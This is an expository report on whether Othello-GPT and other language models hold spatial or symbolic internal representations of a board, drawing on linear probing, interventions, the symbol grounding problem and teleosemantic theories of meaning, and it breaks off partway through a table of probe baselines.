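# Do AI models learn spatial representations of the world or symbolic substitutes? Evidence from board games, blindness and symbol grounding

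## The question and the terms it needs

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network only on lists of move names from the board game Othello, such as "D3, E3". The network learned to predict legal next moves almost without error. Inside it, the researchers found numbers that encode the state of each square on the board, although they had not given the network the rules or a description of the board.

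The network is called Othello-GPT, and people still disagree about what sort of thing those numbers are. They might form a kind of map, in which neighbouring squares have similar codes. They might also be 64 arbitrary labels, plus rules about which labels are next to each other. A program could produce legal Othello moves either way. An older worry is whether a map or a set of labels inside a machine refers to anything outside it.

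The idea of an internal model long predates neural networks. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never used before (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). In this report, an internal model means states inside a system that track the states of some domain and that the system uses to produce its outputs. AI researchers mostly call this a "world model".

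### The game

Othello uses an 8 by 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters A to H name the columns, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from the top. Four discs start on the centre squares: white on D4 and E5, black on E4 and D5. Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The line may run along a row, column or diagonal. The player then flips every disc in between. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player with no such move loses the turn, and a placed disc never moves to another square. Since four of the 64 squares are full at the start, a game has at most 60 moves.

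In a game that opens with "D3, E3", black's disc on D3 traps the white disc on D4 against the black one on D5, so D4 turns black. White's disc on E3 then traps E4 against E5, and E4 turns white. Column D now holds three black discs and column E three white ones, and black's legal replies are F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6. Column F doesn't appear in the text "D3, E3", so to find these replies one has to work out which squares line up and who currently owns each of them. This gets harder as the game goes on, because a single move can flip discs in several directions and a square can change owner many times.

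In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) distinguish three kinds of illegal move. The square may already hold a disc, the new disc may flank nothing, or the move may be legal only for the opponent, which is a special case of flanking nothing. All three depend on the current board.

### Inside the network

Othello-GPT is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes in tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A chatbot's tokens are words and pieces of words, while Othello-GPT's are the names of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network receives each name as an index number, so the input doesn't show that C4 is next to B4. The input also leaves out the disc's colour.

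The network first converts each token into a list of 512 numbers, called activations, and eight layers then update the lists in turn. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step updates the list at each position separately. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the list as a cumulative workspace to which every layer adds its results. The network uses the last list to compute a score for each of the 60 squares. Training adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that govern these steps, until the scores fit the moves that come next in the training games.

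Memorising games cannot explain this result. Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games, after removing every game that opens with C4. Such games make up a quarter of all possible games. On games outside its training data, this version's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

To find out what the activations encode, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regressor that takes activations as input and predicts some chosen variable. A linear probe may use only weighted sums. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias:

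score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. For each Othello square, the probe computes three such scores, for "empty", "mine" and "yours", and predicts the label with the highest score. "Mine" and "yours" are relative to the player about to move. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that linear probes work with these labels, although they had failed with "black" and "white". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count 192 sets of weights for the whole board, three for each of the 64 squares. Each set defines a direction in activation space.

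Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could, as Nanda points out, extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. The result would then reveal little about the network.

Even a simple probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Researchers test this with an intervention, which means changing the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads, for example, a black disc on F6 instead of a white one. They then let the remaining layers run and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board.

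Beckmann and Queloz retell Kenneth Li's analogy for both methods. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, game after game, and begins to call legal moves itself. One of the friends inspects the crow's perch, which corresponds to probing, and finds two kinds of seed arranged in a grid that matches the current position. The friend then rearranges some of the seeds, which corresponds to an intervention, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new position.

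### Three questions

The crow's grid of seeds suggests a more spatial representation than the methods can establish. Suppose the crow had instead kept its seeds in 64 knotholes scattered over the tree and memorised which holes count as neighbours. With some patience, the friend could still have decoded the game, and could still have changed the crow's next call by moving seeds. So it helps to ask separately whether the system tracks the state, what format it holds the state in, and whether its inner states are about anything.

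A system tracks the board state (which squares are empty and which hold a disc of each colour) if something inside it varies with that state and the system uses it. Correct output is not enough to show tracking. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They think it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also point out that if a simple function of the raw input already yields the state, finding the state inside the network reveals nothing about what the network has computed. Othello avoids this second problem because discs flip during play, so a weighted sum over the moves cannot give the full board state.

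Van Duijn and colleagues say that a network has a world model in the weak sense if someone can decode the state of the world from its activations. In their strong sense, the model must also be coherent, affect the network's output and support generalisation to new situations.

The question of format is how the codes for different places relate to one another. In a spatial format, the distances or similarities between codes mirror the relations between places, so nearby squares on the board have nearby codes in the network. A symbolic substitute gives the places arbitrary labels and stores their spatial relations separately, as rules or lists. Conventional software tends to work this way. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, one square of a board is at memory address 1000 and the square beside it is at address 5000, and the program finds neighbours by a rule unrelated to the addresses.

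Grounding is the connection that makes a word or an internal state be about something in the world, without an outside interpreter. The standard illustration, from Stevan Harnad, is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds that every definition leads only to more symbols.

The answers can differ. In a car park, sensors report whether each bay is free or taken, and a computer files the reports under arbitrary serial numbers assigned by the installer. The computer tracks the state of the bays and uses it to direct drivers. Its format is a symbolic substitute, since bays numbered 12 and 13 may be on different floors. Yet the sensors tie each record to a real bay, which gives the system about as good a claim to grounding as a machine can have. A novelist's map of an invented island has a spatial format, but it tracks nothing and refers to no real place.

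The third question is especially hard to answer for Othello-GPT. A computer generated the model's 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, without a physical board or discs. If the model's activations are about anything, they would have to be about the abstract game, and philosophers disagree about whether that kind of structure is enough.

### Two codes for a 3 by 3 board

A simple example shows why a successful probe does not settle which format a model uses. Two systems are each given a three-by-three board with one marker on it and must report which squares are next to the marker.

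The first system uses Code A, which assigns the nine squares nine vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The simplest such vectors are lists of one 1 and eight 0s, with the 1 in a different position for each square. These vectors don't encode the layout, so the system stores it in a separate list of the 12 pairs of squares that share a side, six pairs across and six down. The second system uses Code B, which gives each square its row number and its column number. Two squares are neighbours if the distance between their codes is exactly 1, so this system can compute the neighbours without a list.

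| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in the top-left corner | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Distance to the code of the next square | 1.41 | 1 |
| Distance to the code of the opposite corner | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| How the system finds neighbours | looks them up in the list | computes distances |

Suppose we train a linear probe on each code. The probe gives every square a score, and its answer is the square with the highest score. Code A is easy to read this way because the score for a square is the matching number in the vector, which is 1 for the marker's square and 0 for the rest.

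For Code B, let the marker stand in row r and column c, and give the square in row i and column j the score

i·r + j·c − (i² + j²)/2

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the two activations, with weights i and j, and the last term is the bias. The score equals (r² + c²)/2 minus half the squared distance between the marker and the square being scored. The first part is the same for all nine squares, so the marker's own square, at distance zero, always scores highest. For example, when the marker is in the centre, the centre scores 4, the squares beside it 3.5 and the corners 3. Without the bias, the bottom-right square would score highest wherever the marker stood, because it has the largest weights.

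The probe therefore reads the marker's square perfectly from both codes, and a researcher could not identify the code from the probe's score or from the systems' answers, since both systems name the right neighbours. A stricter probe, limited to one yes-or-no question about the centre square, would fail on Code B because no straight line separates the centre from the squares around it. But it would fail only because the code has just two numbers. Adding r² + c² as a third would remove the problem, and Othello-GPT has 512 numbers to work with.

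The distances do distinguish the codes. In Code A every square is equally far from every other, while the distances in Code B match those on the board. Adding a fourth column would also distinguish them, because Code A would need three new vectors and five new pairs in its list, while Code B could keep its distance rule.

The comparison is less direct with Othello-GPT because all 64 squares have a state at the same time, but one can compare the directions that the probes find for the squares. If the directions for D3 and D4 are more similar than those for D3 and H8, the code partly resembles Code B. Beckmann and Queloz note that training could instead have scattered the directions at random and left other parts of the model to handle the geometry.

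Real systems may well fall in between. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes a similar contrast in research on human and animal navigation, between metric maps, where every position has unique coordinates, and graphs of linked places. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then find their way to targets. Participants took routes they had never travelled and typically chose the shortest one, which suggested to the researchers that spatial knowledge takes the form of a graph with local distances attached to its links. So a list of links should not count as an inferior format that only machines would use.

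There is also evidence that language models use something like Code A's list. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short texts with two stated relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships that follow from them. They spliced activations from different prompts to see how the models stored the information. The models mostly stored separate pairwise links and chained them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in a single coordinate system. The tasks involved relationships such as family ties and orderings, so the result is only suggestive for physical space.

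### Spatial does not mean visual

By definition, a spatial format need not be visual. Code B is spatial, yet it consists of only two numbers, with no colours or viewpoint. A raised map read by touch is spatial as well. So the fact that a model has never seen anything does not show that it cannot represent space.

People blind from birth are the obvious test of that inference, since they acquire spatial knowledge without ever having had sight. According to *Spatial Competence and Brain Plasticity in Congenital Blindness via Sensory Substitution Devices*, they can form a mental representation of a work space by touch as efficiently as sighted people, and can navigate by hearing. *Spatial Knowledge via Auditory Information for Blind Individuals* treats walking as an alternative basis for mental representations of an environment. A model trained only on text cannot touch, hear or walk. Blind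 people's spatial knowledge is therefore good evidence that such knowledge does not require vision, but much weaker evidence that a system could get it from words alone.

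## Whether structure alone can give a model's states meaning

The suspicion that words alone cannot supply meaning predates neural language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. The person matches the shapes of the characters and sends out replies that Chinese speakers accept, but understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

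### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad drew a narrower question from Searle's Chinese room argument and called it the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, instead of meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, 2015). Searle was attacking every kind of AI, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad had only symbolic programs in mind and thought the problem could be solved.

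A typical symbolic program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a virtual world of blocks. Its code specified which virtual objects and actions the words corresponded to, so whatever "block" meant in SHRDLU, it meant because a programmer had said so. Harnad's argument about such programs runs roughly like this:

1. A symbolic program has access only to symbols, which it handles by their shapes, and to the ways they follow one another.
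2. Links between symbols never lead to the things the symbols stand for.
3. A link of another kind could come only from the program's own contact with the world, and it has none.
4. So its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

The Chinese–Chinese dictionary supports premise 2, since its definitions lead only to more symbols. Critics who defend language models usually reject premise 3, because they think the people who wrote a model's training text can connect the model to the world indirectly. Others reject premise 2 because they think a word's relations to other words are part of its meaning, as "unmarried" and "male" are part of the meaning of "bachelor".

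Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, although it has no idea what a coconut is. The argument behind the story has four steps:

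1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The text that a language model learns from contains only form.
3. No learner, however intelligent, can work out the relation from form alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Here critics mostly attack premise 3. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller suppose. People tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things close together. Words also tend to occur together when the things they describe do. Text therefore reflects some of the world's structure, and a good enough learner can recover part of that structure.

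Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Better answers cannot by themselves settle the remaining question about reference.

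### Newman's objection

If text reflects the world's structure, one could argue that a model that recovers this structure has states about the world for that reason alone. The mathematician Max Newman published the classic objection to this kind of argument in 1928, replying to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that science tells us only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things whose own nature stays unknown.

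Newman replied that knowledge of this sort amounts to almost nothing. Suppose someone claims that some relation arranges a spoon, the moon and last Tuesday in a row, with the moon in the middle. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, the claim is true, because we can define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the moon and between the moon and last Tuesday. We could do the same with any three things, so we learn from the claim only that there are three things. To say more, we would have to specify the relation, such as "is next to" or "causes", and that goes beyond pure structure.

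A claim about a neural network could be just as empty. A researcher could pair 64 distinguishable patterns of activation with the 64 squares of an Othello board, call two patterns neighbours whenever their squares are neighbours, and announce that the network contains the board's structure. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the relation in advance, for example as the distance between directions in activation space, and by using interventions to test what the network uses. Finding that a network's states have a certain structure can then be a substantial discovery. But many different things outside the network may share that structure, and the structure alone doesn't determine which of them the states represent.

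### Othello without a board

Othello-GPT is a good test case because its training data consist entirely of index numbers. Suppose someone swaps the numbers for D3 and H8 in all 20 million training games. The network starts with random values for every number, so it has no prior bias towards treating any of them as a corner or a central square. The learning problem is therefore exactly the same. This is true for all 60! (about 8 × 10⁸¹) ways to assign 60 numbers to 60 squares.

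A few of these renamings leave the data unchanged. The eight symmetries of a square are four rotations (including the identity, which moves nothing) and four reflections. All eight keep straight lines straight, so they preserve the rules for trapping discs. Only the identity, the half turn and the reflections in the two diagonals also preserve Othello's opening position, because the others swap its black and white discs. The table shows what these four do to the game that opens "D3, E3".

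| Symmetry | The opening becomes | Black's legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | D3, E3 | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 |
| Half turn | E6, D6 | C3, C4, C5, C6, C7 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A1–H8 | C4, C5 | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A8–H1 | F5, F4 | C3, D3, E3, F3, G3 |

A program that chooses legal moves at random is equally likely to produce any of the four versions. Games that open with C4 therefore make up a quarter of the total, because black has only four possible first moves and the symmetries turn each of them into the others. Someone who had the complete data but no key to the numbers could reconstruct the board only up to these four symmetries, and so could never tell which first move was D3.

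However, the training set from which Li and colleagues removed the C4 games has no symmetry except the identity, so a codebreaker could identify C4 as the opening move that never occurs. The codebreaker would still have learned only C4's role in the data, not its connection to a square on a wooden board.

The board isn't necessary either. In one well-known game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If you write the numbers in a three-by-three magic square, the eight winning triples are its rows, columns and diagonals, so the players are playing tic-tac-toe even if they don't know it.

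The same trick works for Othello. A player can trap discs only along a line of at least three squares, and the board has 38 such lines: eight rows, eight columns and 22 diagonals. We can replace the squares with 64 councillors and the lines with 38 ordered lists of their names. Two party leaders take turns recruiting an uncommitted councillor. A recruitment is legal if, on at least one list, an unbroken run of the rival's supporters stands between the new recruit and one of the recruiting leader's own supporters. Everyone in any such run then changes sides. If the four councillors who correspond to Othello's opening discs are committed at the start, records of this game would match Othello records number for number. A network trained on them from the same initial weights as Othello-GPT would end up with the same final weights.

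So the data alone cannot make the network's states about squares rather than councillors. The argument does not settle what format the states take. A network could give similar codes to councillors who are next to each other on the lists. Its codes would then have the layout of an Othello board, but finding that layout would not show whether they stand for places.

Even if structure alone can't fix what the states refer to, something else may. For example, if an engineer connected Othello-GPT to a robot arm that places real discs, exchanging two index numbers in the network but not in the arm's controls would put discs on the wrong squares. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that understanding a system requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, supports reliable predictions and is coupled to the system by stable "bridge principles".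 For language models, Freeborn thinks that understanding language requires different bridge principles from understanding the world through language, and that people often confuse the two.

### What history could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the missing tie in a system's past. They first separate five things that people call grounding, which differ in what they connect a word or an internal state to:

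| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A sensory or motor representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor. It connects a word such as "dog" to an image within the same system, which leaves unexplained how the image comes to be about dogs. Molyneux's question, whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye a shape known by touch, also concerns a link between two representations. Relational grounding stays within language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem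 remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain referential grounding with teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's meaning depends on what the state is for. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because only pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why hearts still exist. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Correlation alone cannot account for such errors, which is the main reason to appeal to functions.

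The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states two conditions. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying information about it. This would answer Newman's objection, because two things with the same structure can have different histories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Those people saw dogs and wrote about them, so information about dogs reached the model indirectly. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because other people told us about it.

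A follower of Harnad can reply that hearsay about uranium works for us because we learned enough other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", through our own experience, and that a text-only model has no such words to start from. In a 2026 blog post that shares the paper's title, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They don't think it matters for reference, because their first condition requires a causal chain but doesn't require the system itself to have had experience at any point along it. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether that experience is necessary. Someone who thinks meaning has to begin in a system's own experience will reject the condition, whatever researchers find out about language models.

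### The route through fine-tuning

The second condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that task depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two reasons to think that training also selects internal states because they keep track of the world.

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their example, human judges pick the more truthful answer in each pair, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Whether an answer is true depends on how the world is, so internal states that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact and sometimes fail at it, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of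 pumping.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have meaning, since pre-training on text produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's internal states have meaning doesn't depend on how impressive its output is. Simple organisms have meaningful internal states, and a complicated system could produce excellent text without any. Their reply is consistent, but it oddly implies that a model could give the same correct answer to a question about Paris before and after fine-tuning, and that only the later answer might be about Paris.

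Another difficulty is that the judges can prefer only what they believe to be true. Where they share a mistake, training favours states that track their opinion over states that track the fact. The example avoids this by stipulating that the judges rank answers by truthfulness alone. In practice, this route to meaning looks most convincing on subjects where the judges can check the answers.

Two readers who commented on the blog post think the approach makes the criteria for meaning too easy to meet. One observes that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This doesn't count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who explicitly make no claim about understanding. The other reader, Wojciech Kryszak, mentions the PID controller, a common device that keeps a quantity such as temperature or speed at a chosen value. Engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful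 behaviour, so those states would seem to have meaning too. A defender could accept that they do, in a very modest way, but then a heating system can have grounding, and finding it in a chatbot is less significant than it sounds.

### The route through prediction alone

Othello-GPT was not fine-tuned for accuracy, so the case for it depends on the second argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière present as more tentative. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions, and training favours the more efficient solution. Othello-GPT is their leading example, since researchers have found the board state in its activations and changed its predictions by editing that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these activations acquired the function of carrying information about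 the board. They expect this only in limited domains such as games, which have fixed pieces and exact rules, unlike most of what people write about.

The councillors example is a problem for this conclusion. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting index numbers, and the board state follows from the earlier numbers by a fixed rule. Any activation that tracked the board during training therefore also tracked a complicated property of the number sequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly which content a state has misguided, provided that we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That partly helps, because "it tracks the position in the game" explains the network's predictions much better than a long formula about numbers would. But "it tracks who supports which leader" explains them as well as the description in terms of the game does.

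Only the source of the training data could settle which interpretation is right, and that source was a program choosing random legal moves. So on the teleosemantic account, Othello-GPT's states may well be about positions in an abstract game, or about the program's records. A network trained on records of people playing with real discs would more plausibly represent a physical board, even if its weights were identical.

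Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this sort of consequence. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to exactly match a trained model's. The two would give the same answers to every question, but the untrained one would have no grounded states because it has no training history. Anyone who expects meaning to affect what a system does now will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

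The account also implies that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. The body therefore adds nothing to what the model's states refer to, though training on the outcomes of physical actions could.

### Grading a claim of grounding

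*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system's symbols are grounded with an audit. The auditor first specifies the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the population of cases. The audit then produces a profile of separate findings.

One of their worked examples is a small network that learned to navigate a ten-by-ten plane from two-word commands such as "RED WEST". The colour identifies a landmark, and the direction is the way to go from it. Two colours and four directions make eight commands, and training used six of them. The network succeeds at a command if it ends up within 0.5 units of the target.

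| Criterion | What it asks | Result for the navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (G0) | Are the mechanisms inside the system, and did it acquire them by its own learning or evolution? | Yes, in both respects |
| Preservation (G1) | Do single words keep their intended meanings? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Correlational faithfulness (G2a) | Do whole commands have their intended meanings? | Seven of eight succeed |
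| Etiological faithfulness (G2b) | Does a mechanism contribute to success, and did it persist for that reason? | It contributes; the reason it persisted is unknown |
| Robustness (G3) | How much can a small disturbance change the meaning? | Up to 0.840, for a disturbance of size 0.5 |
| Compositionality (G4) | Do the parts combine by rule, even in new combinations? | One of the two unseen commands succeeds |

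Etiological faithfulness is the closest of these to teleosemantics. Its first half is an experiment in which the auditor switches a mechanism off and measures the average loss of success:

effect = P(success with the mechanism on) − P(success with it off)

When Quigley and Maynard disabled the step that combines the direction with the colour, all seven commands that had previously succeeded failed. The effect was therefore 7/8 (0.875), well above the threshold of 0.10 they had set. The second half is about why training kept the mechanism. An experiment on the finished network cannot settle this, because training may have kept the mechanism for some other reason.

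Quigley and Maynard also question whether ordinary neural network training is selection. Evolution keeps some variants and discards others, whereas gradient-based training calculates a small correction to a single set of weights. Anyone who calls this selection has to explain what the variants are and how the effect in question helped one of them persist. Both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's routes need such an explanation. For the fine-tuning route, the audit would require evidence that feedback about success in the world helped to retain the particular mechanism, and better answers after fine-tuning would be only part of that evidence.

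An early version of the paper concluded that language models are not selected for success on tasks in the world unless they learn through grounded interaction. A later version does not judge language models as a class and recommends profiling particular systems on particular tasks. It also separates the format of a system's internal states from their connection to the world. An auditor may, but need not, measure whether distances between these states match distances between their meanings.

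An audit of Othello-GPT would treat the network's learned mechanisms as part of the network and the probes as the auditor's tools, because researchers trained the probes separately. Interventions could show that the network's internal board state contributes to its predictions of legal moves. To find out why training kept that board state, researchers would need evidence such as repeated tests during training or retraining under altered rewards. The auditor would also have to state at the start that the internal states are meant to represent squares, because the audit takes the intended interpretation as given and could instead score the same network on how well those states represent councillors.

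## Reading the board out of a model's activations

We need evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board at all before we ask what format its states have or what they are about. Li and colleagues looked first at the network's output. They generated 3.8 million games beyond the 20 million used for training and checked its top prediction at every point in each one. Only 0.01% of these predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93.29% before training. When the network was trained on human championship games instead, the error rate was 5.17%, but there were only about 140,000 such games.

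A network that tracks the board would produce figures like these, but so might one that predicts legal moves in some other way. The researchers therefore went on to examine the network's activations.

### Training 64 probes

The researchers run games through the trained network and, after each move, save the 512 numbers that one layer has computed. An ordinary Othello program works out the true position, which gives each saved list 64 labels, one for each square. The researchers then train a separate probe for each square to predict its label from the saved numbers, without changing the network's weights. They score the probes on positions held back from training and repeat the procedure for every layer.

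Li and colleagues labelled the squares "black", "white" and "empty". With these labels, their best linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares. They then tried a nonlinear probe, which computes a first set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes weighted sums of the results. It misclassified 1.7% of squares. They concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

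Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) soon overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same network but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table shows the best accuracy they report for each combination.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
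| Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | not reported |

### Why the labels matter

After the opening "D3, E3" it is black's turn, so the black disc on D3 counts as "mine". If black now plays F3, it is white's turn and the disc on D3 becomes "yours", although it is still black.

Suppose the network stores a number m for this square, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black whenever m and t are equal:

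| m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

A linear probe would need a score a·m + b·t + c that is positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. But the scores in the two black rows add up to 2c, and so do the scores in the two white rows. Since 2c can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t), which equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. The nonlinear probe's success is therefore consistent with a network that stores ownership and whose turn it is, with the probe combining them into color.

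The same reasoning explains why linear probes still reached 75% with the old labels. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. About 47% of squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 73.5% of the time, so the linear black/white probes, at 75%, had learned almost nothing about colour.

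It makes sense that training led to "mine" and "yours", because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players with the roles exchanged. A network that codes discs this way can use one set of weights on every turn, while one that coded them as black and white would need two versions of the rule or an extra step to convert colors to roles. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of an attention step that select earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

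They warn generally against "projecting our preconceptions". People looking at a board naturally sort the pieces into black and white, but Othello-GPT's input contains no colours. In their thought experiment, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for distance squared, and Newton's law uses the square. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

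The opposite risk is that a researcher who keeps trying labels will eventually find some that a linear probe can predict. That risk seems small here, because the new labels follow from the symmetry of the game and edits based on them change the predicted moves as expected.

"Mine" and "yours" are egocentric labels, meaning they are relative to the observer or the current player. "Black" and "white" are allocentric, since they don't depend on whose turn it is. Only the ownership of the discs is egocentric. The squares keep their identities when the turn passes (D3 is still D3), so the finding doesn't suggest that the network represents the board from a player's physical position.

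### What a probe has to beat

Some of the 99.6% accuracy could come from guessing, without using the model's activations. Li and colleagues point out that always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time. Nanda and colleagues used 60,000 training games to find the most common state of each square at each point in a game. Always predicting that state was right 61.8% of the time.

A stricter comparison uses an untrained network with random weights. Random weights scramble the list of moves but don't erase it, so a probe can still recover some information about the board. Li and colleagues' probes reached 71% to 75% accuracy on such a network. On the trained network, their nonlinear probes did more than 20 points better, but their linear probes did only a few points better, which is why Li and colleagues dismissed the linear ones. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for their random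 network. That is less than a probe would score by always answering "empty", so Li and colleagues' figure is probably the fairer baseline.

Even a comparison with a random network doesn't show which simple facts about the input a probe might be using. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring this directly. In one example, a probe reads a user's age from a chatbot's activations with 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters in the conversation also reaches 98%. AI models had written these conversations while playing users of a given age, and the age could be predicted from the wording alone. The probe's score therefore can't show that the chatbot has a model of its user.

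Garg's method compares every probe score with two reference points. Let T be the quantity the probe should predict, I the full input to the network, and O a simpler description of that input, which the researcher chooses. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T) is how much the target varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, once we know O. The floor is thus the share of the variation that the best possible predictor could explain from the simple description alone, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from the full input. Only a score between the two can show that the network has computed something beyond the simple description. Garg expresses it as

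share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / headroom

For categories such as the state of a square, researchers measure accuracy instead of explained variation. They usually have to estimate the floor by training ordinary predictors on O.

There would be no headroom if Othello discs never flipped, because the list of who played where would already give the whole board, making the floor equal to the ceiling. Headroom would also shrink if half the moves were missing from the input, because even a perfect reader could not work out the position, which would lower the ceiling.

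Garg saw mostly the second effect in small transformers that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, a probe's score for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score went from 78% to 82% of the way between floor and ceiling, so the network was extracting about as much of the available information as before.

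### The floor for Othello

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors from 1,000 random games. Each builds on the previous one, and none involves working out which discs flip.

| What the predictor knows about a square | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Its position and the number of moves so far | 0.62 | 0.62 |
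| Also whether it was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
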